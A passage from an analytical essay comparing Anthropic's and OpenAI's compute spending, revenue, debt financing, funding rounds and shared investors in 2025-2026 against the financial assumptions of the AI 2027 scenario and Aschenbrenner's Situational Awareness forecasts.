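The lower figure for Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 comes from Epoch AI and consists of $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference. The higher figure comes from a leaked draft of the prospectus, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026). The page is partisan, but its figures for early 2026 match the later filing.

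Dean's forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right for OpenAI, but the company lost far more money than they suggest. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays a leaked version of OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified, showing revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, which is consistent with a compute bill of about $16 billion but doesn't confirm it. If all costs are treated as cash, the budget identity has roughly $16 billion of compute and $18 billion of other costs on one side, and $13 billion of revenue and a $21 billion shortfall on the other. Revenue fell only $3 billion short of the compute bill, and the supplement has no row for the other $18 billion of costs.

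In 2026 OpenAI's planned compute bill exceeds its expected revenue by about $15 billion, before salaries. Anthropic's revenue is almost twice its compute bill, and the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. So in 2026, unlike in the AI 2027 scenario, the lab that earned the most did not plan to spend the most.

If Anthropic spends the same on compute in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion. OpenAI's $50 billion would be 1.7 times as much, down from more than twice as much in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates the ratio would shrink by a quarter each year, and the two labs would spend the same amount in about 2028.

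### Ordering compute before the revenue exists

A lab has to decide on next year's compute long before it knows next year's revenue. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American compute, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

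Dean's leader would face the same problem. To use $100 billion of compute in 2027, it must sign most of the contracts during 2026, when it earns $45 billion. If its revenue then arrives a year late, it earns $45 billion again in 2027 and is $55 billion short for compute, before any other costs. Investors might cover a shortfall of that size once, but the contracts usually run for several years.

Amodei made this argument to Dwarkesh Patel with larger numbers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If the trend continued, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and a lab that believed this could commit to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The company would need at least $200 billion of new money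 in the first year, about twice what Anthropic raised in the largest share sale in history.

He was fairly sure that AI would match Nobel Prize winners within a few years. He was much less sure how soon customers would pay for it, and mentioned delays of one, two and five years, though he doubted it would take five. He had therefore ordered enough compute for strong growth, but not enough for another year of tenfold growth.

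Dwarkesh Patel thought that this did not fit Amodei's own forecasts. He argued that if such systems were a year or two away, a lab could use any unsold chips for research, and a lab with $1 trillion of compute would have an advantage over one with $300 billion. Amodei replied that the advantage would be small, because each doubling of training compute yields roughly the same improvement, and that the larger spender might go bankrupt first. In AI 2027, AI does the research and chips for experiments are scarce, so unsold chips would be worth more than Amodei allowed. They would still bring in no revenue, and the lab would depend on investors' patience for as long as customers were slow to buy.

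On Amodei's account, a lab fixes its compute in advance, so if demand is higher than expected, it makes a profit but has fewer chips left for research. If demand is lower, it has plenty of research compute but loses money. In the scenario, OpenBrain has record sales and ample research compute in the same year. A real lab could do that only if it forecast its sales almost perfectly or could buy more chips at short notice.

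OpenAI made the opposite case to its investors in the spring memo that Kim obtained, which had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". It argued that a shortage of compute now limits what a lab can offer, and that a lab with more compute can serve hundreds of millions of people and be more generous to software developers. OpenAI had identified over 8 GW of capacity and planned to have 30 GW by 2030. Anthropic was reportedly planning at least 10 GW over the next few years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks*.

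Amodei put the cost of compute at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, 30 GW would cost $300 billion to $450 billion a year, while OpenAI forecasts revenue of just over $280 billion for 2030. The plan therefore needs cheaper compute, more revenue than OpenAI forecasts, or a great deal of outside money even in 2030.

Demand in 2026 was much higher than Anthropic had prepared for. Its run rate rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, close to the tenfold growth Amodei had decided not to buy compute for. By April, paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Axios reported that when Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. The downtime pushed some business customers to competitors, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026).

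Anthropic responded by renting SpaceX's data centre in Memphis and buying $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter. If it used all of that short-term compute within the quarter, the purchase made up about half of its compute spending. The short-term compute cost significantly more than compute under its long contracts, and the company reported an operating loss of $567 million. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the noncash charge, fell from 19 to 15 per cent, a drop worth about $700 million on revenue of $17 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how many sales it lost.

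OpenAI's extra compute let it raise its limits and cut prices, which probably helped it match Anthropic's growth rate in the third quarter. The extra compute did not give OpenAI a lead in revenue, and investors became less keen on its shares in the spring, which Axios attributed to its spending. Neither lab has yet been through a year in which demand fell short, so Amodei's warning about bankruptcy is untested. The results of 2026 are better evidence of the cost of ordering too little compute than of ordering too much.

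Anthropic has since taken on far more of the risk that he described. Its purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in September 2026, and its total commitments, including leases, are $895.4 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 80 per cent of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the compute. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

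About $70 billion of the total falls due within 12 months. If other costs stay at a third of revenue, Anthropic needs about $105 billion of revenue over that period to pay this from its own earnings, 30 per cent more than October's run rate. Tom's Hardware estimates that once the suppliers deliver, the five biggest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year, which would take about $155 billion of annual revenue on the same assumption. Anthropic's 2028 revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion would more than cover this. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) warns that the company could struggle to pay if demand for products such as Claude Code is close to its limit.

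Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which develops competing models, up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia chips into 2029. From early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

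## Outside capital and the trillion-dollar buildout

A lab whose revenue does not cover its spending needs investors or lenders. The cloud companies that rent it chips often need outside capital too, because they pay for the equipment years before rental income covers the cost. AI 2027 largely assumes that both will find the money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for this assumption in June 2024 in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Situational Awareness.

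### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner started with the cluster that trained GPT-4, which had about 10,000 H100e and by his estimate cost $500 million to build. He then extended to 2030 the growth trend in compute for the largest training runs, about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold every two years. He expected the world's total AI investment to grow more slowly, doubling each year.

| Year | Largest cluster, H100e | Its cost | Its power | World AI investment that year |
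|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion |

Aschenbrenner called these back-of-the-envelope numbers, and the last cost is especially rough. At 2022 prices, a cluster 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion. He gets down to $1 trillion by assuming that a dollar buys about 35 per cent more computing each year. Six years of that improvement, counting from 2024, would cut the cost to about $830 billion, but eight years, counting from 2022, would cut it to $450 billion. The power figures assume one kilowatt per H100e in every year, so the 2030 cluster would need more than a fifth of the electricity that the United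 States generates.

Aschenbrenner did not think money was the main obstacle. The people he knew who were planning clusters worried about power, land and permits. He expected investors to keep paying because every tenfold increase in spending had so far produced enough revenue to justify it. OpenAI's run rate had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. He wrote that a company that reached $10 billion in early 2025 and kept doubling every six months would reach $100 billion in mid-2026, though at that rate it would take until the autumn. To show that such revenue was plausible, he imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers buying an AI add-on for $100 a month, which would bring in $140 billion a year.

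He treated $100 billion in AI revenue as a threshold. Google, Microsoft and Meta each had total revenue of $100 billion to $300 billion at the time, so AI would become a very large part of their business. He expected their share prices to rise and thought they could sell bonds worth hundreds of billions. He predicted they would end up "each investing many hundreds of billions (at least)". A trillion dollars a year would be about 3 per cent of American GDP. He compared this with Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, when private investment over the decade came to about 40 per cent of a year's GDP.

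### Several companies, then one government project

Aschenbrenner's argument about money concerns several big companies at once. In his figures, even the trillion-dollar cluster of 2030 takes only about an eighth of that year's AI investment. He expected some concentration, and suggested in a footnote that the largest cluster would take a growing share of the world's chips as the field narrowed to a few leading labs. But he thought one company might not be able to build the 2030 cluster, and that a national consortium might be needed.

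Situational Awareness describes a single dominant developer only in a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, where the government creates it. Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, and that Congress will provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He bases this on security rather than investors' preferences. He thinks startups cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, and officials will not leave a decisive military technology to a chief executive. By late 2026 neither had happened, and the leading labs were still competing and raising money separately.

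AI 2027 also has the White House consider giving one lab its rivals' data centres. Neither forecast therefore explains why private investors would finance one lab and abandon the others.

### The forecast against 2026

The total investment figures have been too low so far. After their first-quarter results, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital equipment in 2026, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, puts the total at close to $800 billion by adding Oracle, equipment on finance leases and customers' advance payments. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

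Hyperscaler capex is an imperfect measure of AI investment because it includes things like Amazon's warehouses and leaves out AI spending by everyone else. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment directly, at 0.9 per cent of world GDP in 2026, 1.3 per cent in 2027 and 1.4 per cent in 2028. If world GDP is $110 trillion, that is roughly $1 trillion, $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. An older forecast, UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* (2025), put AI capex at $423 billion in 2025, $571 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2030.

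| Year | Aschenbrenner | AI 2027 | Banks' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $300 billion | – | $423 billion (UBS) |
| 2026 | $500 billion | $600 billion | about $1 trillion (Goldman Sachs) |
| 2027 | over $1 trillion | $1 trillion | about $1.4 trillion (Goldman Sachs) |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | – | about $1.5 trillion (Goldman Sachs) |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | – | $1.3 trillion (UBS) |

If Goldman Sachs is right about 2026, investment reached AI 2027's $1 trillion a year early. Some of that money went on higher server prices caused by a shortage of memory chips. To reach Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion in 2030, investment would have to grow by almost 70 per cent a year from 2026. Hyperscaler capex has been growing about that fast, but neither Goldman nor UBS expects this to continue. Their forecasting record is poor, though, and UBS's figure for 2026 was out of date within months.

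The money also came before the revenue that Aschenbrenner thought would prompt it. By the end of October 2026, no company had reported a $100 billion run rate from AI. Anthropic was closest with $81 billion, and it was not one of the big technology companies he had in mind. Even so, the hyperscalers had been raising their budgets all year.

His forecast for single clusters was too high for 2025 but close for 2026. In mid-2025, a year after the essay, the largest disclosed clusters held 100,000 to 150,000 H100s, while his trend implied about 300,000. By September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation, according to Epoch AI, was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 near Memphis, at about 946 MW, almost exactly the 1 GW he expected for that year. His trend reaches 10 GW in 2028. OpenAI plans a 3.2 GW site in Georgia for that year, so a 10 GW cluster would probably have to combine several sites.

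Aschenbrenner was right that power would be hard to get. Dubach's May 2026 review of his essay, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reports that buyers of the largest gas turbines were waiting up to six years and that manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. Even a lab with unlimited money could have skipped that queue only by buying another customer's place.

Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund named after the essay, and the fund held $1.5 billion by the time of a profile in Fortune (2025). He presumably gains if investors come to agree with him.

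### The cloud companies outspend their cash

Until recently, hyperscalers paid for data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Epoch AI (2026) fitted trends to the combined accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle for the three years to March 2026. Capex was growing by about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 per cent. On those trends, combined capex would pass combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

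The companies reach that point at different times. Oracle already had, and Amazon was reaching it in 2026. Alphabet follows in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft only in the second half of 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the operating cash left after capex, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web, although its operating cash flow rose by 30 per cent.

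The five companies need outside money to continue the capex trend. Suppose capex and cash flow were both about $700 billion a year when they crossed. A year later, capex would be $1.2 trillion and cash flow about $860 billion, a gap of about $330 billion. If both trends lasted until 2030, cash flow would cover little more than a quarter of capex. Epoch AI cautions that it is only extrapolating trends, and that changing the start date of the cash-flow trend moves the crossing by about three months in either direction. FactSet's estimates show capex growing much more slowly after 2026, to just over $900 billion in 2028. At that rate, cash flow would soon catch up again.

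The hyperscalers are still profitable. They pay for a server upfront but, in calculating profit, spread its cost over an assumed working life of five or six years. If chips lasted only three or four years, the companies' profits would be much lower. FactSet finds the longer lives plausible so far, because chips that Nvidia launched three to six years ago still rent and resell at good prices. But those prices are partly due to a chip shortage and could fall when it ends.

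Outside money has come through several channels:

- **Bonds and loans.** The five companies' new debt rose from 9 per cent of capex in their 2024 financial years to 32 per cent in the year to mid-2026, and their total debt reached about $700 billion.
- **New shares.** Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion sale in June 2026, the largest by a company already on the stock market. About $45 billion of it was for general purposes such as AI capex, and most of the rest was to cover taxes on employees' shares.
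- **Leases.** The companies have signed leases worth about $820 billion, mostly for data centres, that have not started yet and so do not appear as debts in their accounts. Somebody else, often a private credit fund, pays for the building.

Four of the five have plenty of room to borrow more, since their debts are at most about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The exception is Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build capacity for OpenAI. It has also signed 15- to 19-year leases worth almost three times its planned capex for the coming year. In July 2026 S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above speculative grade, partly because so much of its business depends on one customer. Lenders became cautious first about the company most closely tied to a single lab, which is a bad sign for any lab hoping to finance a very large lead through one provider.

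### Borrowing against a lab's lease

A lab can also use borrowed money without borrowing much itself. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the $50 billion American buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Some of the debt is for chips, and the rest is for the buildings that will house them.

For the chips, investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company created solely to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, can take over the lease or arrange the sale of the systems, and must then make up most of what the investors are still owed.

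Broadcom's promise covers $30 billion of the debt, and the interest rate on the rest gives some idea of how risky lenders considered Anthropic alone. The largest protected part, $24 billion, pays 5.75 per cent, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 per cent. If Broadcom's promise accounted for the whole difference, it would save about $660 million a year on the $24 billion, but the true saving is smaller because the protected investors are also repaid first.

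Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct buildings with 1.43 GW of capacity. They will rent this capacity to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which will supply it to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack does not pay. Even so, the debt on one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York State, carries an interest rate of 7.75 per cent, which Epoch AI attributes to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

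Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its evidence partly supports this. Investors assembled much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so they were lending against growth that had not happened yet. But they lent only $4.5 billion, or 13 per cent of the chip debt, without a guarantee from Broadcom. The rest depended partly on Broadcom's credit, and the building loans depended partly on Google's. The case shows that a lab can borrow on a huge scale when a richer supplier wants to sell it chips, but not that lenders would do the same for a lab on its own.

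Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first of a series that could support more than 20 GW through 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. At the same price, the chips alone would cost about $700 billion, or 20 times the first deal. Broadcom could hardly guarantee most of that as it guaranteed the first $30 billion, so lenders would have to take more of the risk or other suppliers would have to offer guarantees too.

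The same deals give a rough price for a lab's equipment. Chips cost about $34 billion per gigawatt and buildings about $11 billion, for a total of $45 billion, excluding the developers' own spending. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, or $225 billion to $270 billion of equipment each at this price. Some of that equipment is older and probably cost less. Even so, the two labs would each have used roughly as much equipment as the fictional OpenBrain, whose compute in 2026 cost about $200 billion.

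### What the labs have raised

OpenAI needs more outside money than Anthropic. Its planned spending on compute alone in 2026 exceeds its expected revenue by about $15 billion. If its other costs stayed at 2025's $18 billion, it would fall about $33 billion short, compared with $21 billion in 2025. Staff and marketing costs have probably grown, which would widen the gap, but some of those costs are share-based pay, which uses no cash.

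The need for outside capital could grow a great deal by 2030. To reach its target of 30 GW, OpenAI would need about 28 GW more than it had at the end of 2025. At $45 billion per gigawatt, that is $1.3 trillion of equipment, most of which other companies would own. At the rents Amodei quotes, OpenAI's compute bill for 2030 would exceed its own revenue forecast by $20 billion to $170 billion.

So far, investors have kept pace. Your AI Reference (2026), a news digest, reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If OpenAI received all of that money at once, it could cover more than three years of shortfalls the size of 2026's. The figures for Anthropic's first three rounds in the table come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and those for its spring 2026 round come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). The listing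 figures, including those for SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The last column shows the money raised divided by the valuation.

| Date | Company | Raised | Valuation | Rough share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 6% |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7% |
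| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | 8% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% |
| June 2026 | SpaceX (listing) | $85.7 billion | $1.77 trillion | 5% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (listing) | $107.3 billion | $1.1 trillion | 10% |

Anthropic raised 30 times as much in November 2026 as in March 2025 and sold a similar share of the company each time. A lab can keep doing this while its valuation rises about as fast as its spending. When the valuation stops rising but spending keeps growing, each round takes a larger share from the existing owners, and they may prefer to build a smaller data centre.

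Anthropic had spent little of this money before it listed. The blogger thezvi calculates that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more than they used in the first half of 2026. With the proceeds of the listing, it would have about $240 billion. That is more than three times its commitments due over the next 12 months, and enough to pay the average annual cost of its five largest compute contracts for a little over two years.

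### The stock market as a source of money

Anthropic is the only independent frontier lab on the stock market. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, up from a planned 825 million and above its original price range. It raised another $26 billion in a private sale to six companies that make or supply chips or cloud services. *Investors who own shares in several rival labs* looks at what such investors want. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and fell back to about $95 by the afternoon, according to CBS News.

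SpaceX had listed in June at $135 a share and opened at $150. Much of its business is rockets and satellites, so its investors were buying more than AI. OpenAI filed to go public a week after Anthropic, according to PitchBook (2026), but it enters 2027 unlisted. It still depends on private investors, who have funded it generously, while Anthropic can sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's $965 billion valuation rests on demanding assumptions. PitchBook calculated that it required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with 40 to 50 per cent left after the direct costs of serving customers. Even if Anthropic meets its 2028 target of $190 billion to $200 billion, its revenue would have to grow by roughly 30 to 55 per cent in each of the next two years. The margin looks easier to achieve than the revenue, since PitchBook estimated it at about 44 per cent for the second quarter and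 the prospectus later gave a much higher figure. The price at the listing was even higher. Morningstar thought the shares were worth $92, while Melius Research expected them to reach $155 within two years.

Sceptics compare the spending with the whole industry's sales. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, the investor dcahn (2026) updates an estimate he has made since 2023 of how much revenue AI must earn to justify what companies are spending on data centres. His figure was $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had a run rate of $105 billion in August 2026. Cloud companies and other developers also have AI revenue, but it would have to be enormous to close the gap. As the required revenue has risen, investors have so far responded by putting in more money.

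Investors' patience has begun to vary. FactSet notes that the American stock market outperformed every hyperscaler except Alphabet in the year to July 2026. Orders for a recent $25 billion Amazon bond sale were 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in March. In the weeks before Anthropic's listing, worries about infrastructure spending and rising debt pushed technology shares down, according to a Reuters report in NDTV Profit's *$83 To $111.5 In One Trade*. *What a funding squeeze would do to the gap between labs* considers what would happen if outside funding became unavailable.

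### Enough capital for more than one leader

Premise 2, that investors cover the spending that revenue does not, has held up well. The leading lab in AI 2027 needs roughly $100 billion of outside money over two years. OpenAI raised more than that in one round, and Anthropic did so in one month. SpaceX raised almost as much in its listing, though it has other uses for the money. Together the three companies raised about $410 billion in 2026.

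This success makes it harder for one lab to outspend the others. Anthropic raised about $202 billion during the year, roughly 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, but OpenAI planned to spend about 1.7 times as much on compute as Anthropic was on course to. DeepMind can draw on Alphabet's capex of about $200 billion for the year.

Even with equal access to capital, a lab could still gain a large lead by spending more boldly. If it committed all its cash and borrowed against its leases while the others held back, it might have twice their compute for a year or two. In 2026 OpenAI, the lab with less revenue, was the bolder buyer.

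## Investors who own shares in several rival labs

In AI 2027, investors fund OpenBrain's growth and its rivals cannot raise enough to keep up. This is harder to imagine when rival labs share many investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did by late 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), using PitchBook's records, counted at least 95 investors with money in both.

### Who owns what

The table lists some of the largest overlapping stakes. The OpenAI figures come mainly from The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* and Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. Most of the Anthropic figures come from KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

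| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | Another frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion agreed in February 2026, $35 billion of it conditional | up to $33 billion since 2023 | – |
| Microsoft | over $13 billion by late 2025, more in March 2026 | up to $5 billion agreed in November 2025, more at the listing | – |
| Nvidia | $30 billion in early 2026 | up to $10 billion agreed in November 2025, more at the listing | xAI |
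| Google | – | up to $40 billion pledged | owns Google DeepMind |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | several rounds, including November 2026 | in talks in February 2026 to invest hundreds of millions | xAI |
| Sequoia Capital | since 2021 | $3 billion in 2026 | xAI |
| Coatue | November 2026 round | $4.75 billion since 2025 | – |
| Altimeter | its biggest bet ever, by its own account | $2 billion in May 2026 | – |
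| ICONIQ | shares received when OpenAI bought Statsig | $6 billion by the end of 2025 | – |

Sources differ on how much Amazon has already paid Anthropic. KSL reports at least $13 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports $18 billion, with $15 billion to follow. Both sets of figures total $33 billion, so Amazon probably paid a $5 billion instalment between the two reports.

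After Anthropic's listing, Amazon owned 14.7 per cent of the company and Google 13.7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the listing price of $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $159 billion and $149 billion. Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares, and would own 23.8 per cent if it exchanged them all. But its agreement caps its ownership at 12 per cent, and it chose not to waive the cap, as Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports. The cap presumably uses a larger share count that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue, since Amazon's stake is already above 12 per cent.

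Amazon's stake in OpenAI is much smaller. Its first $15 billion bought a little under 2 per cent of the company at the March 2026 valuation. The other $35 billion depends on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving AGI, and OpenAI does not expect to list before 2027. The $122 billion round therefore probably gave OpenAI no more than $87 billion to spend in 2026.

Microsoft owns much more of OpenAI than of Anthropic. It held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, though later funding rounds have diluted that stake. If it invested its full $5 billion in Anthropic at the valuation of the time, roughly $350 billion, it got about 1.4 per cent.

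*Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes technology companies' stakes in AI labs as hedges on their own AI work. That description fits Google best, since it owns one frontier lab outright and a seventh of another. Google also bought shares in SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX took over xAI.

Overlap among the labs' financial investors is common but far from universal. A June 2026 Wired analysis, as summarized by NDTV, found that OpenAI and Anthropic shared about 90 investors, who made up 42 per cent of OpenAI's backers and almost a third of Anthropic's. Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital had backed OpenAI but not Anthropic, while Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst had backed Anthropic but not OpenAI. Counting investors gives a $1 million investment the same weight as a $1 billion one, so these figures are a poor guide to how much of either lab's money came from shared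 investors.

### How backing rivals became normal

Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, used to back only one company in each new field. Their partners often sat on its board and saw its plans and accounts. An investor in two competitors could pass one company's secrets to the other, or sacrifice the weaker investment to help the stronger. Founders avoided such investors, so a firm known for backing rivals risked being turned away by promising startups.

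The AI labs' growth weakened this norm. In the Los Angeles Times article *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* (2026), Ethan Choi of Khosla Ventures says that some firms have "lowered the bar for conflicts" because companies like these may not come along again. An OpenAI investor who refused to buy Anthropic shares missed a large gain. Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.5 trillion at its listing (counting shares it has yet to issue), and Menlo Ventures' investment of about $1 billion had become a stake worth $14 billion.

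Late investors also tend to be less involved than early ones. A fund that buys a fraction of 1 per cent of a lab in a $30 billion round rarely gets a board seat, so it has less confidential information to leak. Some conflicts remain, however. Deep News' *Capital Shows No Allegiance* cites BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, which joined Anthropic's February 2026 round even though its director Adebayo Ogunlesi sits on OpenAI's board.

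OpenAI tried to preserve the old norm against investing in rivals. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in October 2024 that OpenAI, while raising $6.6 billion, had asked investors not to fund five competitors: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity and Glean. The first three develop advanced models, and the last two sell AI search. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said in a court case brought by Elon Musk that the company had not imposed a general ban. He said it had warned investors with access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors.

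The request had little visible effect. Nvidia, MGX and the asset manager Fidelity joined the October round, and all invested in xAI within about three months. Fidelity also joined Anthropic's March 2025 round and helped lead its September round. Altimeter, another OpenAI investor, joined the September round too.

A lab can demand exclusivity when investors are competing for a small number of shares. OpenAI could perhaps do so when raising $6.6 billion, but few investors can fill a $122 billion round, and nearly all of them can also afford to buy into Anthropic. A lab that must raise more to outspend its rivals therefore has less control over what else its investors buy. Under Altman's version of the rule, an investor who broke it would keep its shares and lose only access to information.

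### One investor, two labs

Suppose lab A can spend $30 billion of its own revenue on compute and lab B can spend $20 billion, a ratio of 1.5. An investor has $100 billion to put into the two labs and thinks A has a 60 per cent chance of beating B. Both labs will spend everything they receive from the investor on compute.

In a winner-take-all market, suppose each dollar invested in the winner returns $2.50 and each dollar in the loser returns nothing. In a market with room for two, suppose the winner returns $2 and the runner-up $1.20.

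| | All $100 billion to A | $50 billion to each |
|---|---|---|
| Return, winner-take-all | 60% chance of $250 billion, 40% chance of nothing (average $150 billion) | $125 billion for certain |
| Return, room for two | 60% chance of $200 billion, 40% chance of $120 billion (average $168 billion) | $160 billion for certain |
| Compute spending, A and B | $130 billion and $20 billion | $80 billion and $70 billion |
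| Spending ratio | 6.5 | 1.1 |

Splitting the money gives this investor a certain return, but lowers the average return by $25 billion in the winner-take-all market and by only $8 billion in the market with room for two. An investor who expects several labs to do well therefore has little reason to choose between them, and splitting the money narrows the spending ratio from 1.5 to 1.1. An investor who expects one lab to take everything earns more on average by picking one, but must accept a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. A pension fund or a sovereign wealth fund that expects a single winner may therefore still split its money.

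The example also assumes that shares in both labs cost the same relative to what the winner will be worth, but investors usually pay more for the favourite. If A's shares cost 1.5 times as much as B's on that measure, a dollar in either lab has the same average return, because A's 60 per cent chance of winning is 1.5 times B's 40 per cent. Only an investor who thinks A's chances are better than the price implies would then put everything into A.

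Actual prices in November 2026 did not point to one dominant lab. Anthropic's listing price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI's latest round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). If investors believed that one of the two would win everything and that the prize was the same for both, those prices would imply odds of about 54 to 46. These odds are only illustrative, because the prices also reflect current revenue, debts and what investors think second place is worth.

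Investors who own shares in rival labs can still favour one of them. Newcomer spoke to investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic for *Latest Fundraising Efforts Show OpenAI & Anthropic on Divergent Paths* and found them much keener on Anthropic. One described "infinite demand" for Anthropic's shares among long-term investors such as mutual funds. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion, cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and had received $11 billion by 6 November. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion two weeks later. The two sales are not fully comparable, because one was a public listing, but investors in both labs did not feel obliged to fund them equally.

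Investors' preference for Anthropic over OpenAI tends to narrow the compute gap between the two labs, because Anthropic has less. It would start to widen the gap if Anthropic overtook OpenAI in compute and investors still preferred Anthropic.

### Supplier equity that comes back as purchases

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have a reason to invest that a pension fund lacks, because part of their investment returns as revenue when a lab spends it on their chips or cloud services. If a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in a lab, the lab might spend the whole sum renting the company's servers. If the servers cost $6 billion to provide, the company makes a $4 billion profit on the rental, so the shares effectively cost it $6 billion. A pension fund would pay the full $10 billion. The discount is real only if the lab would otherwise have spent the money elsewhere, since Amazon gains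 nothing extra from purchases that Anthropic would have made anyway.

In practice, the labs promise to buy much more than the suppliers invest:

- In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity.
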